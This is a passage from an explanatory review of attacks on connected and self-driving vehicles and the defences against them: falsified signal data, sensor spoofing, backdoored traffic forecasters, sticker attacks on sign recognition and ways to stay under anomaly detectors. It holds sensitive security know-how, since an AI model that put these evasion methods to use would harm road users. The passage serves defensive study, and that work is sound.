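Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew which algorithm the junction used. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal* (Huang, Wong and colleagues, 2020) removed that assumption. The attacker first trains a surrogate model to imitate the control logic, much as in a transfer attack, then uses it to choose the false data.

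### Learned signals and traffic forecasts

Some newer signal controllers use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which light to turn green and is rewarded for shorter queues and delays. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) argues that earlier studies of attacks on such controllers often assumed an unrealistically powerful attacker. It considers a roadside attacker with minimal information about one visible lane and no access to the model, who sends reports of vehicles that don't exist. Because the controller can choose only from a fixed set of signal phases that don't conflict, false reports might give the green light to the wrong queue, but they can't turn the lights green for crossing traffic at the same time.

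Traffic forecasts often come from neural networks that treat the roads as a graph and predict conditions at each point from recent measurements there and nearby. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (2026) tests attacks on the forecasts that five such models make for a chosen corridor. The attacks did more damage on a dataset where each measuring point had fewer neighbours to compensate for false values. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist attacks by training it on attacked data, helped only against the type of attack used. Against another type, the model could do worse than one with no defence.

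An attacker can also poison a forecasting model's training data. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) describes a backdoor much like the one in the BadNets sign detector. The trigger is a chosen pattern in the recent measurements, which makes the model predict what the attacker planned, such as clear roads during a jam. The attacker doesn't need to know what kind of model the victim will train, but does need full access to the training data and must later get the trigger pattern into the live data. The harm depends on what a traffic authority does with the forecast.

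### What a signed message proves

Digital signatures make it harder to invent vehicles. They are part of the US scheme for V2X, the radio messages that vehicles exchange with each other and with roadside equipment. Each vehicle signs its messages using a certificate issued in advance, and receivers check the signatures before acting on them. A valid signature shows that the message came from someone with a valid certificate and hasn't been altered since. An outsider therefore can't simply run 1,000 imaginary cars from a server, as the researchers did on Waze.

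But a signature doesn't show that the message is true. Chen and colleagues assumed that the certificate scheme worked perfectly, and their attack still succeeded because the attacker's car signed its false position under its own identity. An attacker can do this by altering the software in the car's radio unit, or by sending the unaltered unit false readings from elsewhere in the car, which the unit signs as usual.

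Misbehaviour detection aims to fill this gap by checking what messages contain. Software can test whether a car's reported movements are physically possible and consistent over time, but an attacker who invents a realistic journey will pass both tests. It can also compare the report with an independent measurement, which is harder for the attacker to control. I-SIG had no such measurement because all its data about a car came from that car's own messages. Chen and colleagues suggested using the vehicle detectors already buried at many stop lines, or adding cameras. In *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, Shen, Wan and colleagues took up the idea of checking messages against roadside sensors.

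### False objects in shared sensor data

Messages between cars are harder to check when they contain sensor data instead of just a position and a speed. In collaborative perception, nearby cars combine their lidar data so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors, such as a cyclist behind a lorry. Companies have tested such systems on roads in several countries. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) examines what an attacker could do with control of one participating car.

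If the cars share raw lidar points, the attacker can add a false car by placing a computer model of one in the scene and calculating where the lidar's beams would have hit it. The resulting points have the same geometry as a real scan. To keep up with the traffic, the attacker prepares each set of false points from the previous scan, taken a tenth of a second earlier.

Hiding a real car is harder, because the other participants' points still show it. Replacing its points with road surface worked only 5% of the time. The researchers had more success with an adversarial example, in which the points traced a shape around the car that was computed to stop the neural network from recognising it. The appearing attack needs only convincing false data.

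Cars can instead share feature maps, which are the intermediate results inside a neural network, or finished lists of objects. Attacking feature maps requires knowledge of the model's internals, but every participating car carries a copy of the model. The team tested each attack in 300 simulated scenarios with three to five connected cars:

| What the cars share | False object appears | Real object disappears |
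|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature maps | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Lists of objects | 98.7% | 0.3% |

The figures for false objects count any detection that overlapped the intended spot at all, which favours the attacker. The 0.3% figure is low because leaving a car off one list achieves nothing if another participant still lists it. Sharing lists therefore protects well against hiding attacks, but it loses much of the accuracy that makes sharing sensor data attractive.

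Zhang and colleagues also recorded data from three real cars at Mcity, a test town at the University of Michigan, and applied the attacks to the recordings. In one scenario, Baidu's Apollo software stopped for a false vehicle that appeared to cross its path. In another, the attack hid an approaching car during a merge until it was too late for Apollo to avoid it, and Apollo reported a collision, which happened only in the emulation.

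Their proposed defence is a form of misbehaviour detection in which cars check each other's view of the road. Each car divides the area around it into free, occupied and unknown space and broadcasts this as a small map. The receiving car merges the maps, drops areas where they conflict, and always trusts its own. It then compares the merged map with the objects detected by the shared perception system. A detected object in free space is probably false, and an occupied space with no detected object probably contains something the attack has hidden.

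The paper's main result is that this detects 91.5% of attacks with a false-alarm rate under 3%, but its breakdown by attack type gives lower detection rates of 81% to 84%. The tests accounted for an attacker who also falsifies the map their own car sends. In the merging scenario, the warning came 2.1 seconds before the potential collision. An earlier scheme had cars vote on whether an object was real, but an attacker can defeat it by sending the false data only to the victim.

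The cross-check works only if at least one honest car can observe the place being checked. In the simulated scenarios, honest cars' maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim. Coverage would probably be much lower on a road with few connected cars. The cross-check also performs worse on small objects, with a false-alarm rate about 12 percentage points higher for false pedestrians than for false cars. If honest cars are not in the majority, the system may find a conflict between maps but be unable to tell who caused it.

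*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) presents a newer attack that alters the apparent position and orientation of objects while evading anomaly detection. The attacker watches how traffic develops and times a series of changes to provoke unsafe driving. Small shifts are probably hard to catch by comparing shared maps, because the maps never agree perfectly and the software has to ignore minor conflicts. The paper proposes checking each object separately and reports that this detects such local changes better.

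## When does a fooled sensor change what the car does?

A car's software processes many camera images or lidar scans every second and mostly reacts to what persists across several of them, so an attack that fools a single image may have no effect on the car. But later steps in the software can also enlarge an error, and a small shift in an object's apparent position can then cause hard braking. Researchers need to test whole systems to find out which will happen, and they rarely do. The 2025 review of sensor attacks by Zhang and colleagues includes 59 that target object detection or localisation, and researchers had tested only 4 of them with sensor fusion running.

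### Between the sensor and the brakes

Suppose a sticker hides a parked van from one camera image. The tracker already has a record of the van and usually keeps it for up to about three seconds without a new detection, so the attacker has to keep hiding the van for longer than that. A false object also has to last for several frames before the planner brakes for it.

Tracking can also help the attacker. If a false object appears in most frames but not all, the tracker may fill the gaps and output a continuous path. An attacker who shifts a real object's bounding box for a few frames can make the tracker continue along the wrong path. Researchers call this tracker hijacking.

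Zhang and colleagues tested another attack on recorded driving data, changing the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker kept cars and motorcycles separate, so it dropped the car's record and started a new one, which was too short for the prediction software to use. The system still detected a vehicle but no longer forecast where it would go.

Fusion often blocks an attack on one sensor, because a pedestrian missing from the lidar data may still appear in the camera image. How well this works depends on which sensor dominates the combined result. Some researchers have built objects that fool cameras and lidar together, and others have placed false lidar points where the lidar outweighs the camera. Fusion also requires synchronised sensor data. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second, the combined detector missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

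An error in the car's own position can also spread, because the car uses that position to work out where everything else is. In a third experiment, a position error of less than a metre made the software predict that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. All three experiments show that such errors can spread, but they don't measure how often this would happen on the road.

The error must also matter to the car's planning in that particular scene. A false obstacle straight ahead nearly always does. A misread sign or a wrong prediction causes harm only in some scenes, such as when another vehicle is close enough to be in the way.

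### A ghost car nearby and a ghost car further off

Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to make a car brake hard by spoofing its lidar. The obvious one is to create a ghost car so close ahead that the planner has to brake immediately. This is difficult because it takes many accurately placed false points. The researchers consider a ghost less than 5 metres away hard to create against modern lidars and robust detectors. Hiding an object at close range is similarly difficult because the sensor picks up more detail there.

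An attacker could instead create a moving ghost further away. In a made-up example, the ghost appears 40 metres ahead in the next lane, 3.5 metres to the side, and drifts towards the car's lane at 1.2 metres per second. It isn't in the way yet, but software that extends its path will predict that it will reach the middle of the car's lane in about three seconds, and the planner may brake hard to avoid the predicted collision.

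Zhang and colleagues judge the moving ghost more feasible, and they think existing equipment can sustain one for long enough. They base this on expert judgement rather than tests: for each attack, two specialists independently diagrammed how the error would spread, then settled their differences. The review also concludes that attacks through tracking and prediction need high precision over many consecutive frames. Many newer lidars randomise their timing, which scatters the false points and could make the ghost's path too erratic. The amount of scatter depends on the device, but the moving ghost is probably a greater threat to older lidars.

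### Small errors and long forecasts

Prediction can enlarge an error because it extends recent motion into the future. The simplest possible predictor draws a straight line through an object's last two positions. If these are Δ seconds apart and the later one is wrong by e metres, the forecast for T seconds ahead is wrong by

e × (1 + T / Δ).

If a car calculates an object's velocity from two positions half a second apart and assumes that velocity stays constant, a 20-centimetre error in the second position grows to 1.4 metres after three seconds. Trained predictors use more information, but they can be similarly sensitive.

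In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) attacked three trajectory predictors on three sets of recorded traffic. The attacker drives a real car near the target along a slightly altered path that is an adversarial example for the prediction network. The target's sensors measure this path correctly, so the attack needs no false sensor signal. The researchers limited the path to speeds and accelerations typical of ordinary traffic, and kept it within 1 metre of the original so that the car would stay in its lane.

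On average, the altered paths raised the prediction error by about 150%. In 62.2% of attacks, the forecast was off by more than 1.85 metres, or half a lane, which the researchers consider enough to change the target's decisions. When they limited the alterations to 20 centimetres on one of the datasets, the average sideways error was still 1.31 metres. Knowing the model's internals made little difference, because the altered path has to be one a real car can drive, which limits the options.

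Attacks were less effective when they had to be sustained. On the same dataset, attacks on a single forecast caused an average sideways error of 2.49 metres, and 53.6% of them passed the half-lane threshold. When the attack had to distort every forecast for three seconds, the average error fell to 0.95 metres and 22% passed the threshold. The same stretch of driving feeds several forecasts, so the attacker can't choose the best path for each one separately.

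In one simulated case, a car driving straight ahead appeared to be changing lanes. The planning rules then called for braking at 12 metres per second squared, which is harder than most cars can brake and could cause a rear-end collision. The team reproduced the attack on Baidu's Apollo in a simulator. The attacker must drive the altered path exactly, probably under computer control.

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, later produced more realistic paths by building a model of vehicle motion into the search, and used them to make a simulated car drive off the road or into other vehicles. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, found that training on attacked data improved predictions under attack by 46% but worsened them by 3% on normal data. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024) cautions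 that the usual measures of forecast error cannot show how an attack affects the vehicle.

*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on trajectory prediction that uses a parked car, so the attacker doesn't need to drive precisely. The researchers placed cardboard around the parked car, which made an approaching car's lidar software misjudge the parked car's position and orientation. Because these errors kept changing, the tracking software calculated that the parked car was moving, and the prediction software forecast that it would pull out.

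Placing the cardboard at random could produce a harmless false path that pointed away from the road. A brute-force search found positions that caused sudden braking, but they stopped working when the approaching car drove at a different speed. The researchers therefore optimised the positions over a range of speeds and reported a collision rate of up to 63% on recorded data. Since the parked car never moves, these collisions appear to be conflicts between forecast and planned paths, not crashes. The attack also worked on the researchers' own test car, but it assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the target's software.

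The attack might fail on Apollo. According to a review by Zhang and colleagues, Apollo smooths an object's path before forecasting it and may make no forecast for an object that is hardly moving, such as a parked car. Apollo also uses the kind of neural predictor attacked in 2022 only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise it relies mainly on the lanes. These details also qualify the results of the 2022 paper, which has the same lead author as the review.

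### Stickers against cars on sale

The best evidence on finished products concerns traffic signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether stickers could stop four car models from recognising a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign. They borrowed or rented the cars, which were 2023 and 2024 models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States.

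The team chose the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: RP2, a later version of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers; SIB, from 2019; and FTE, from 2022, whose developers had reported success against one unnamed commercial car. None of the code was public, so they rebuilt all three. They computed each attack on two openly available detectors, then tried it on the cars without knowing anything about the cars' software.

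Not every car recognised both signs, which left five combinations of car and sign. With three attacks and two detectors, this made 30 test combinations. The researchers ran each one three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park:

| Car and sign | Attacks that worked | Car remembers the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
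| Car 3, 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded, one version each of RP2 and SIB, and both worked in all three runs. The other 28 never worked, and FTE failed on all four cars. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models.

Car 2's stop-sign recognition failed every time against two of the attacks, and the other cars' recognition never failed, so the 6.67% average doesn't describe any of the cars. One of the two attacks, RP2, had transferred between research models less than 20% of the time. The researchers could not explain why a commercial product was more vulnerable to it than those models had been.

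The researchers judged success by whether the car displayed the sign to the driver at the right moment. The test shows that Car 2 can miss a stop sign, but not that it would drive through a junction without stopping. They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the US cars with sign recognition sold in 2023. This seems high, because they counted all the sales of five brands to keep the four they tested anonymous, and tested only one model from each of the four.

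### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is a major reason for the failures. They showed a sign to each stationary car for one or three seconds, covered it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. These cars store the sign and its location until they pass it, far longer than an ordinary tracker would.

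Memory makes hiding a sign much harder than faking one. Suppose a car takes 20 images as it approaches and remembers any sign it detects in even one of them. Suppose also that each image is an independent chance. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of images has to succeed 20 times in a row:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or 12%.

An attack that makes a false sign appear in only 10% of images needs to succeed just once:

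1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, or 88%.

Consecutive real images look almost the same, so their results are not independent. If all 20 always gave the same result, the figures would return to 90% for hiding and 10% for faking. The real figures lie between these and the ones for independent images.

Wang and colleagues use a more general version. They divide the distance d at which the car can detect the sign into n equal segments and measure the attack's success rate in each, hᵢ for hiding and aᵢ for faking. A car at speed v that needs t seconds to memorise a sign has d / (v × t) chances to do so. The success rates for the whole approach are

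hiding = Π hᵢ^(d / (n·v·t))

faking = 1 − Π (1 − aᵢ)^(d / (n·v·t)),

where Π means multiplying the results for all the segments. If both attacks work half the time and the car has five chances, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking 97%.

The distribution of successes matters as well as the average. An attack that always hides the sign in one half of the approach and never in the other has an average success rate of 50%, but the car will always memorise the sign. When the researchers applied their formula to the three attacks on the models they were designed for, the results changed considerably:

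| Hiding attack, white-box | Average success per image | Estimated success with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

By contrast, SIB's method for faking a sign had an estimated success rate of 87.6% against cars with memory. When the researchers transferred it to other models, the estimate was still 64.2%, compared with 12.4% for hiding a sign. They calculated these rates from printed signs photographed outdoors and did not try to fake signs for the commercial cars. If the formula is roughly right, faking a sign is more dangerous than hiding one for cars with memory.

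Memory also doesn't explain all the results of the commercial test. Car 1 had no memory for stop signs and still resisted every attack, while Car 2 had it and was the only car to fail. The differences between the research models and the cars' own software probably matter at least as much as memory.

### Mostly a laboratory problem?

These results are fairly reassuring. Most of the published sticker attacks failed on cars on the market, even though their developers had reported good results. Sign memory, smoothed paths and lane data all make attacks harder, and carmakers have reasons besides security to use them, such as coping with a sign that a lorry briefly hides. Many of the higher success rates come from attackers who knew the model's internals or from tests of a single component.

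The opposite view is that the tests understate the danger because carmakers disclose so little. Wang and colleagues could not inspect the cars' software, so they could only try general-purpose attacks. An attacker could buy the same car, test hundreds of stickers on it in private and keep the one that works. That sticker would probably work on other cars with the same software. The researchers also agreed with the manufacturers not to name the cars, so owners of Car 2 don't know their car has the weakness.

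The low test speed may also have made hiding harder. A sign a car can detect from 50 metres away stays in view for about 22 seconds at 5 mph but only about 3 seconds at 35 mph. If the car needs one second to memorise the sign and an attack succeeds 80% of the time in each second, the formula gives an overall success rate of 0.7% at 5 mph and 49% at 35 mph. The researchers chose 5 mph because it was the car park's speed limit.

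Both views are partly right. A failed transfer attack is good evidence that the sticker doesn't work on that car, but weak evidence that the car is secure. The commercial test refutes the idea that one published sticker will fool most cars, but it doesn't show how many models have a weakness like Car 2's. Manufacturers are in the best position to find out.

### Deception and obstruction on public roads

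The attacks on cars described so far were demonstrations, nearly all by researchers. Their success rates measure what an attacker could do under the test conditions, not how often anyone tries it on a public road. Real attacks would also be hard to count, because a projected pedestrian or a laser pulse leaves nothing behind, and the car's log may show only that it braked for an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues classify the mildest errors as indistinguishable from ordinary faults. A short list of confirmed cases would therefore be weak evidence that attacks are rare.

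In 2023 protesters in San Francisco used a simpler method to disable driverless taxis on public roads, placing traffic cones on their bonnets. This obstructed the cars without deceiving them, because the cones were really there and stopping was a reasonable response.

Some cases fall between the two. According to Zhang and colleagues, Wan and others found that ordinary objects in carefully chosen places can make planning software brake or take a detour unnecessarily. The sensors report the objects correctly, but the planner is too cautious. It needs better rules for when it is safe to continue, while a driverless taxi with a cone on its bonnet needs someone to remove the cone. Better perception would not solve either problem.

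## Which defences hold up against an informed attacker?

An informed attacker knows which defence a car uses and designs the attack to get past it. A defence can stop every published attack and still fail against an informed one, so its test results mean little unless we know who tested it and how.

Researchers often recommend sensor fusion as a defence. Of the 48 perception studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, 16 propose a multi-sensor defence, often without evidence that it would stop the attack described in the same paper. Only seven of the 48 present attacks on fusion itself.

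### When two sensors disagree

In late fusion, each sensor's software produces its own list of objects, and a further step matches the lists. It projects each lidar box onto the camera image and measures how well it overlaps with a camera box:

IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box.

IoU stands for "intersection over union". If two boxes, each 100 pixels square, are offset horizontally by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000 in total, so the IoU is 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the software treats them as one object.

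The designer also has to decide what happens to an object that only one sensor reports. Suppose an attacker has falsified one sensor and the others work normally:

| Rule | False object | Hidden real object |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two sensors must report it | Rejected | Missed |
| One of two sensors is enough | Accepted | Detected |
| Two of three sensors must report it | Rejected | Detected |

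If an attacker fools one of two sensors, the other can protect against either false objects or hidden ones, but not both. A vehicle that brakes only when both sensors detect an object will not brake for a false one, but an attacker can hide a pedestrian from it by fooling either sensor. A third sensor solves this if both unaffected sensors can detect the object, but a camera at night or a low-resolution radar may not.

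Early fusion combines the sensors' data before detecting objects. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) describes a version in which the software projects every lidar point onto the camera image, attaches the visual features it finds at that pixel, and passes the enriched points to a single detector. This leaves no separate lists of camera and lidar detections to compare. Whether the camera data can override the lidar data depends on how much weight the network learned to give each sensor, which the designer may not know.

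The evidence is mixed on how much each sensor influences a fusion model. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that camera-only attacks had limited effect on vehicles with several sensors, and identified lidar as the sensor whose security matters most. But *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng and others, 2023) attacked fusion models through the camera alone. A carmaker would have to test its own model to know which sensor has the most influence.

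*What Would Trojans Do?* also proposes two defences. One is a monitor that estimates how unlikely a disagreement between sensors is. The other builds a separate track of each object from each sensor's data and combines only the finished tracks, so a false measurement from one sensor can't immediately corrupt the tracks from the others.

### Attacks that make the sensors agree

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR*, looked for a single object that a car's camera and lidar would both miss. An object's shape determines where laser pulses hit it and how light and shade fall on it in a photograph, so the researchers could attack both sensors by changing only the shape of an everyday object such as a traffic cone. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across several object types and fusion algorithms, and it still worked when they recorded 3D-printed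 objects with real sensors. In simulation, a car running Baidu's Apollo software hit the object every time.

The attacker only has to leave the object on the road, without aiming a laser or touching the car. But computing the object's shape requires knowing the internals of the target's networks. Radar may not help either, since Khan and colleagues describe a 2024 attack by Zhu and others in which objects interfered with camera, lidar and radar together.

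Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, took a different approach. They found that existing lidar spoofing attacks could not disrupt camera-lidar fusion, so they exploited the fact that an ordinary camera measures direction but not distance. A point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears

u = f × X / Z

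pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. Doubling both X and Z leaves u unchanged. The attacker places false lidar points nearer or further away than a real car, but inside the cone of space that the car's box covers in the camera image. This cone is called a frustum. The lidar then reports a car at the wrong distance, and the camera confirms that there is a car in that direction.

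An overlap check limits this attack but doesn't stop it. In an idealised case, a false car of the same size, centred on the same line of sight, has an IoU with the real one of

(shorter distance / longer distance)².

If the real car is 30 metres away and the threshold is 0.5, a false car passes the check at any distance from about 21 to 42 metres. An error of 9 metres is enough to cause hard braking or to delay braking until it is too late.

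The frustum attack requires a real vehicle in the right place and a clear line of sight to the lidar, but no knowledge of the detection model. According to Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, it worked against six perception architectures, and three defences designed against false lidar data failed to detect it. The attacker must also control the distance of the false points, which randomised pulse timing makes difficult. Duke Pratt School of Engineering's *WARNING* (2022) suggests countering the attack with depth-measuring cameras or data from nearby cars. Radar might also expose the false distance, because it measures distance independently.

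Khan and Hasan simulated an attack that uses an infrared projector to put a pedestrian or car into the camera image and a spoofer to add matching lidar points. The attacker needs a line of sight to both sensors, a good estimate of their relative positions, and timing accurate to tens of milliseconds. In 400 recorded street scenes, the detector accepted 176 of 200 false cars and 166 of 200 false pedestrians, or 85.5% overall.

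This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the researchers built no hardware. They copied cars and pedestrians from other recordings, and a good detector should recognise those. They also used PointPillars, which in its original form processes only lidar points, and they don't report a run with the lidar points alone, so we can't tell how much the camera half of the attack contributed. Khan and colleagues, who include a smaller version of the experiment in their review, acknowledge that infrared filters, sunlight and overexposure could spoil the projected image. The simulation supports only the conclusion that this detector would usually accept matching false data in both sensors if an attacker could produce it.

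An attack with a light-bending film needs the closest access. Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich placed such a film over a car's lidar and cameras, according to USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026). The film shifted the view by 20 degrees, which would make an object 30 metres straight ahead appear about 10 metres to the side (30 × sin 20°). Objects were detected in the wrong places, but detection confidence barely fell. In tests that included a research vehicle, the shift affected lane detection and lidar positioning enough that it could send a car into the opposite lane.

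Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker has to touch the sensors, but that anyone can reach them from outside the car. Film over one sensor should make its data conflict with data from the others, which sensor fusion can detect, but matching film over all of them would remove the conflict. The Munich team proposes looking for physical traces of the film in the sensor data and checking whether the scene makes sense. Inspecting the sensors before each trip could also reveal the film.

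### Checks against physics and past frames

Real vehicles can't jump sideways or change speed instantly, so software can compare each measurement with what a model of the vehicle's motion predicts. SAVIOR, a system that Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues presented in 2020 for drones and ground vehicles, is one example. Detectors of this type often add up the differences over time:

S = max(0, previous S + |r| − b),

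where r is the difference between measurement and prediction, and b is an allowance for ordinary error. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold.

In a made-up example, a car receives ten position measurements a second, b is 5 centimetres and the threshold is 50 centimetres. A sudden jump of a metre triggers the alarm at once. Measurements that keep differing from the prediction by 10 centimetres add 5 centimetres to S each time and trigger the alarm in just over a second. But an attacker who knows b can keep every difference at exactly 5 centimetres, so S never rises.

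If the car's filter corrects its position by half of each difference, the estimate still moves by 2.5 centimetres per measurement, or 25 centimetres a second. At that rate, it drifts 0.9 metres in 3.6 seconds, enough to take a car off a local road. The check can guarantee a maximum speed of undetected drift if the motion model is accurate and the attacker can't also falsify its inputs. Lowering b slows the attacker down but causes more false alarms.

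*PhyScout* (2024) extends the idea to perception by checking whether sensor data is consistent across space and time. This should catch a false object that appears suddenly, but a frustum attack that moves a false car smoothly along the camera's line of sight would probably be harder to catch.

The best recent tests with informed attackers were done on drones. Asif, Veksler and colleagues trained an attack program called SLEIGHT to push a drone off course while keeping its data plausible. According to USENIX's summary, they tested it against four intrusion detectors, including two of the most advanced, PID-Piper and ConFIDe. SLEIGHT went undetected by PID-Piper more than 90% of the time and by ConFIDe more than 95% of the time. It shifted the path or landing point of a single drone by up to about 11 metres in tests that included real flight-control hardware.

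At the same conference, Han and Kim presented an attack that exploits a delay in a drone's software. A false rotation measurement affects the controls immediately, but the software that estimates position doesn't detect the error until slower satellite fixes arrive. The attack steered drones into a target area 10 metres in radius more than 85% of the time and evaded an anomaly detector. Cars don't depend on rotation sensors to stay upright, so these percentages don't apply to them. A similar delay could still matter in any vehicle whose controls respond to a sensor reading before its software has checked it.

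Physical checks also have trouble with signals that obey the laws of physics. Yahia, Alla and colleagues used mirrors to redirect a lidar's own pulses, which created false obstacles or hid real ones. The false obstacles triggered emergency braking in a vehicle running the Autoware driving system. Pulse fingerprinting, which lets a lidar reject foreign pulses, should not help because the redirected pulses are the lidar's own.

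### Training on attacks

In the notation used earlier for adversarial examples, adversarial training looks for the model settings θ that achieve

min E[ max L(θ, x + d, y) ], with the maximum over all d in S.

For each training image x, the program finds a change d that raises the loss as much as possible. It then adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the loss on the altered image, and repeats this throughout training.

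Mądry and colleagues tried adversarial training on small photographs in ten categories and tested it against an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Their ordinary network classified 95.2% of clean images correctly but only 3.5% under attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 45.8% and lowered accuracy on clean images to 87.3%. The trained network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

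Their results also show that testing only against a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. When they trained the same network only on the one-step fast gradient sign method, it scored 95.1% against that method but 0% against the stronger multi-step attack.

Adversarial training gives no mathematical guarantee, and its benefit depends on which input changes the network is trained to resist. A network that resists small changes to every pixel may still misread a sign with a conspicuous sticker. The studies of trajectory prediction and traffic forecasting described earlier ran into similar limits. Training on altered pixels also doesn't protect against a lidar point at a false distance.

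### Guarantees against patches

Certified defences come with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the output for a given image. PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) is a certified defence against stickers that works by covering parts of the image. The designer assumes a maximum sticker size and chooses a set of masks so that, wherever the sticker is, at least one mask covers it completely.

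The software classifies the image once with each mask. If every result is the same, that result must come from the image and not the sticker, because one of the masks hid the sticker. If the results differ, the software takes each masked image that gave a minority result and adds a second mask, trying every possible position. It accepts the minority result only if the result stays the same each time. Otherwise it uses the majority result.

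The proof applies to any image that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. If a sticker produces a wrong minority result, one of the second masks will cover the sticker and restore the correct label, so the software will reject the wrong one. If the correct result is in the minority, the mask that produced it already covers the sticker, so a second mask can't change the result.

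On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean images correctly. It guaranteed the correct answer for 62.1% of images when a square patch covered up to 2% of the image. Knowing the defence doesn't help an attacker with those 62.1%, because the guarantee rests on a proof that covers every such patch, not only those used in known attacks.

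The guarantee has strict limits, though. It doesn't cover a larger sticker, or several stickers that no single mask can hide. A car close to a sign might crop the image so tightly that the sticker fills far more than 2% of it. With 36 masks, the software must also run the classifier at least 36 times per image, while a car has only a fraction of a second to respond. And the proof covers only how an image is labelled, so the software would still label a sharp projection of a pedestrian as a pedestrian.

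### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

In an adaptive evaluation, the tester attacks the model and its defence together. If D measures how suspicious an input looks to the detector, the tester can search for the change that achieves

max L(θ, x + d, y) − λ × D(x + d), over all d in S,

where λ sets how much importance the search gives to avoiding detection. This requires a D that responds smoothly to small changes. If it doesn't, the tester has to approximate it or try many inputs, and a poor approximation can make a weak defence look strong.

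In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 defences published at leading machine-learning conferences. The developers had already tried to test these defences with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence. An attack by an independent team is evidently a better test than the developer's own.

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, a 2020 paper that described an attack using up to 200 false lidar points, also proposed two defences, CARLO and SVF. Both check whether an object blocks the laser from reaching what lies behind it, as a solid object would. CARLO cut the attack's average success rate from about 80% to 5.5%, and SVF cut it to 2.3%, but the frustum attack later got past both.

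Pulse fingerprinting had a similar history, holding up well against one hiding attack until Sato and colleagues adapted their laser to it.

Many recent results therefore need careful reading. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues report that their BB-Validator was 100% successful against an attack that creates false shadows in lidar data. They designed that attack themselves, so the result is little evidence of how well the defence would work against other attacks. *From Threat to Trust* reports 94.93% success against targeted attacks on data that cars share with each other, and that figure is also little evidence of how well its defence would work against other attacks.

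A poor dataset can also make a defence look better than it is. In work in progress presented at VehicleSec, Lazeski, Zohner and colleagues examined detectors for false messages on a car's internal network. They found that many common test datasets contained only simple, obvious attacks, and that the detectors learned quirks of the data instead of general signs of an attack.

The EU-funded GuardAI project is working on defences that can run on a vehicle's limited computers. Its report *D2.2* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, January 2026) covers "purification", which tries to remove an attack from an image before the detector processes it, and checks that compare the outputs of two vision tasks. *D2.2* describes its experiments as early baselines, with more realistic tests to follow.

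Khan and colleagues note that academic researchers have little access to the fusion software in commercial vehicles. Sign memory and randomised pulse timing already give some products on sale useful protection, but a manufacturer may include these features without having tested its cars against an informed attacker.

### Thirty-six false alarms an hour

A detector must also stay quiet when nobody is attacking. At 10 frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour. If the detector wrongly raises an alarm on 0.1% of them, that makes

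36,000 × 0.001 = 36 false alarms an hour.

Khan and Hasan give typical camera rates of 10 to 30 frames a second, and at 30 the figure is 108. At 10 frames a second, one false alarm every 1,000 hours would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 36 million frames. A test on a few thousand images can't establish a rate that low.

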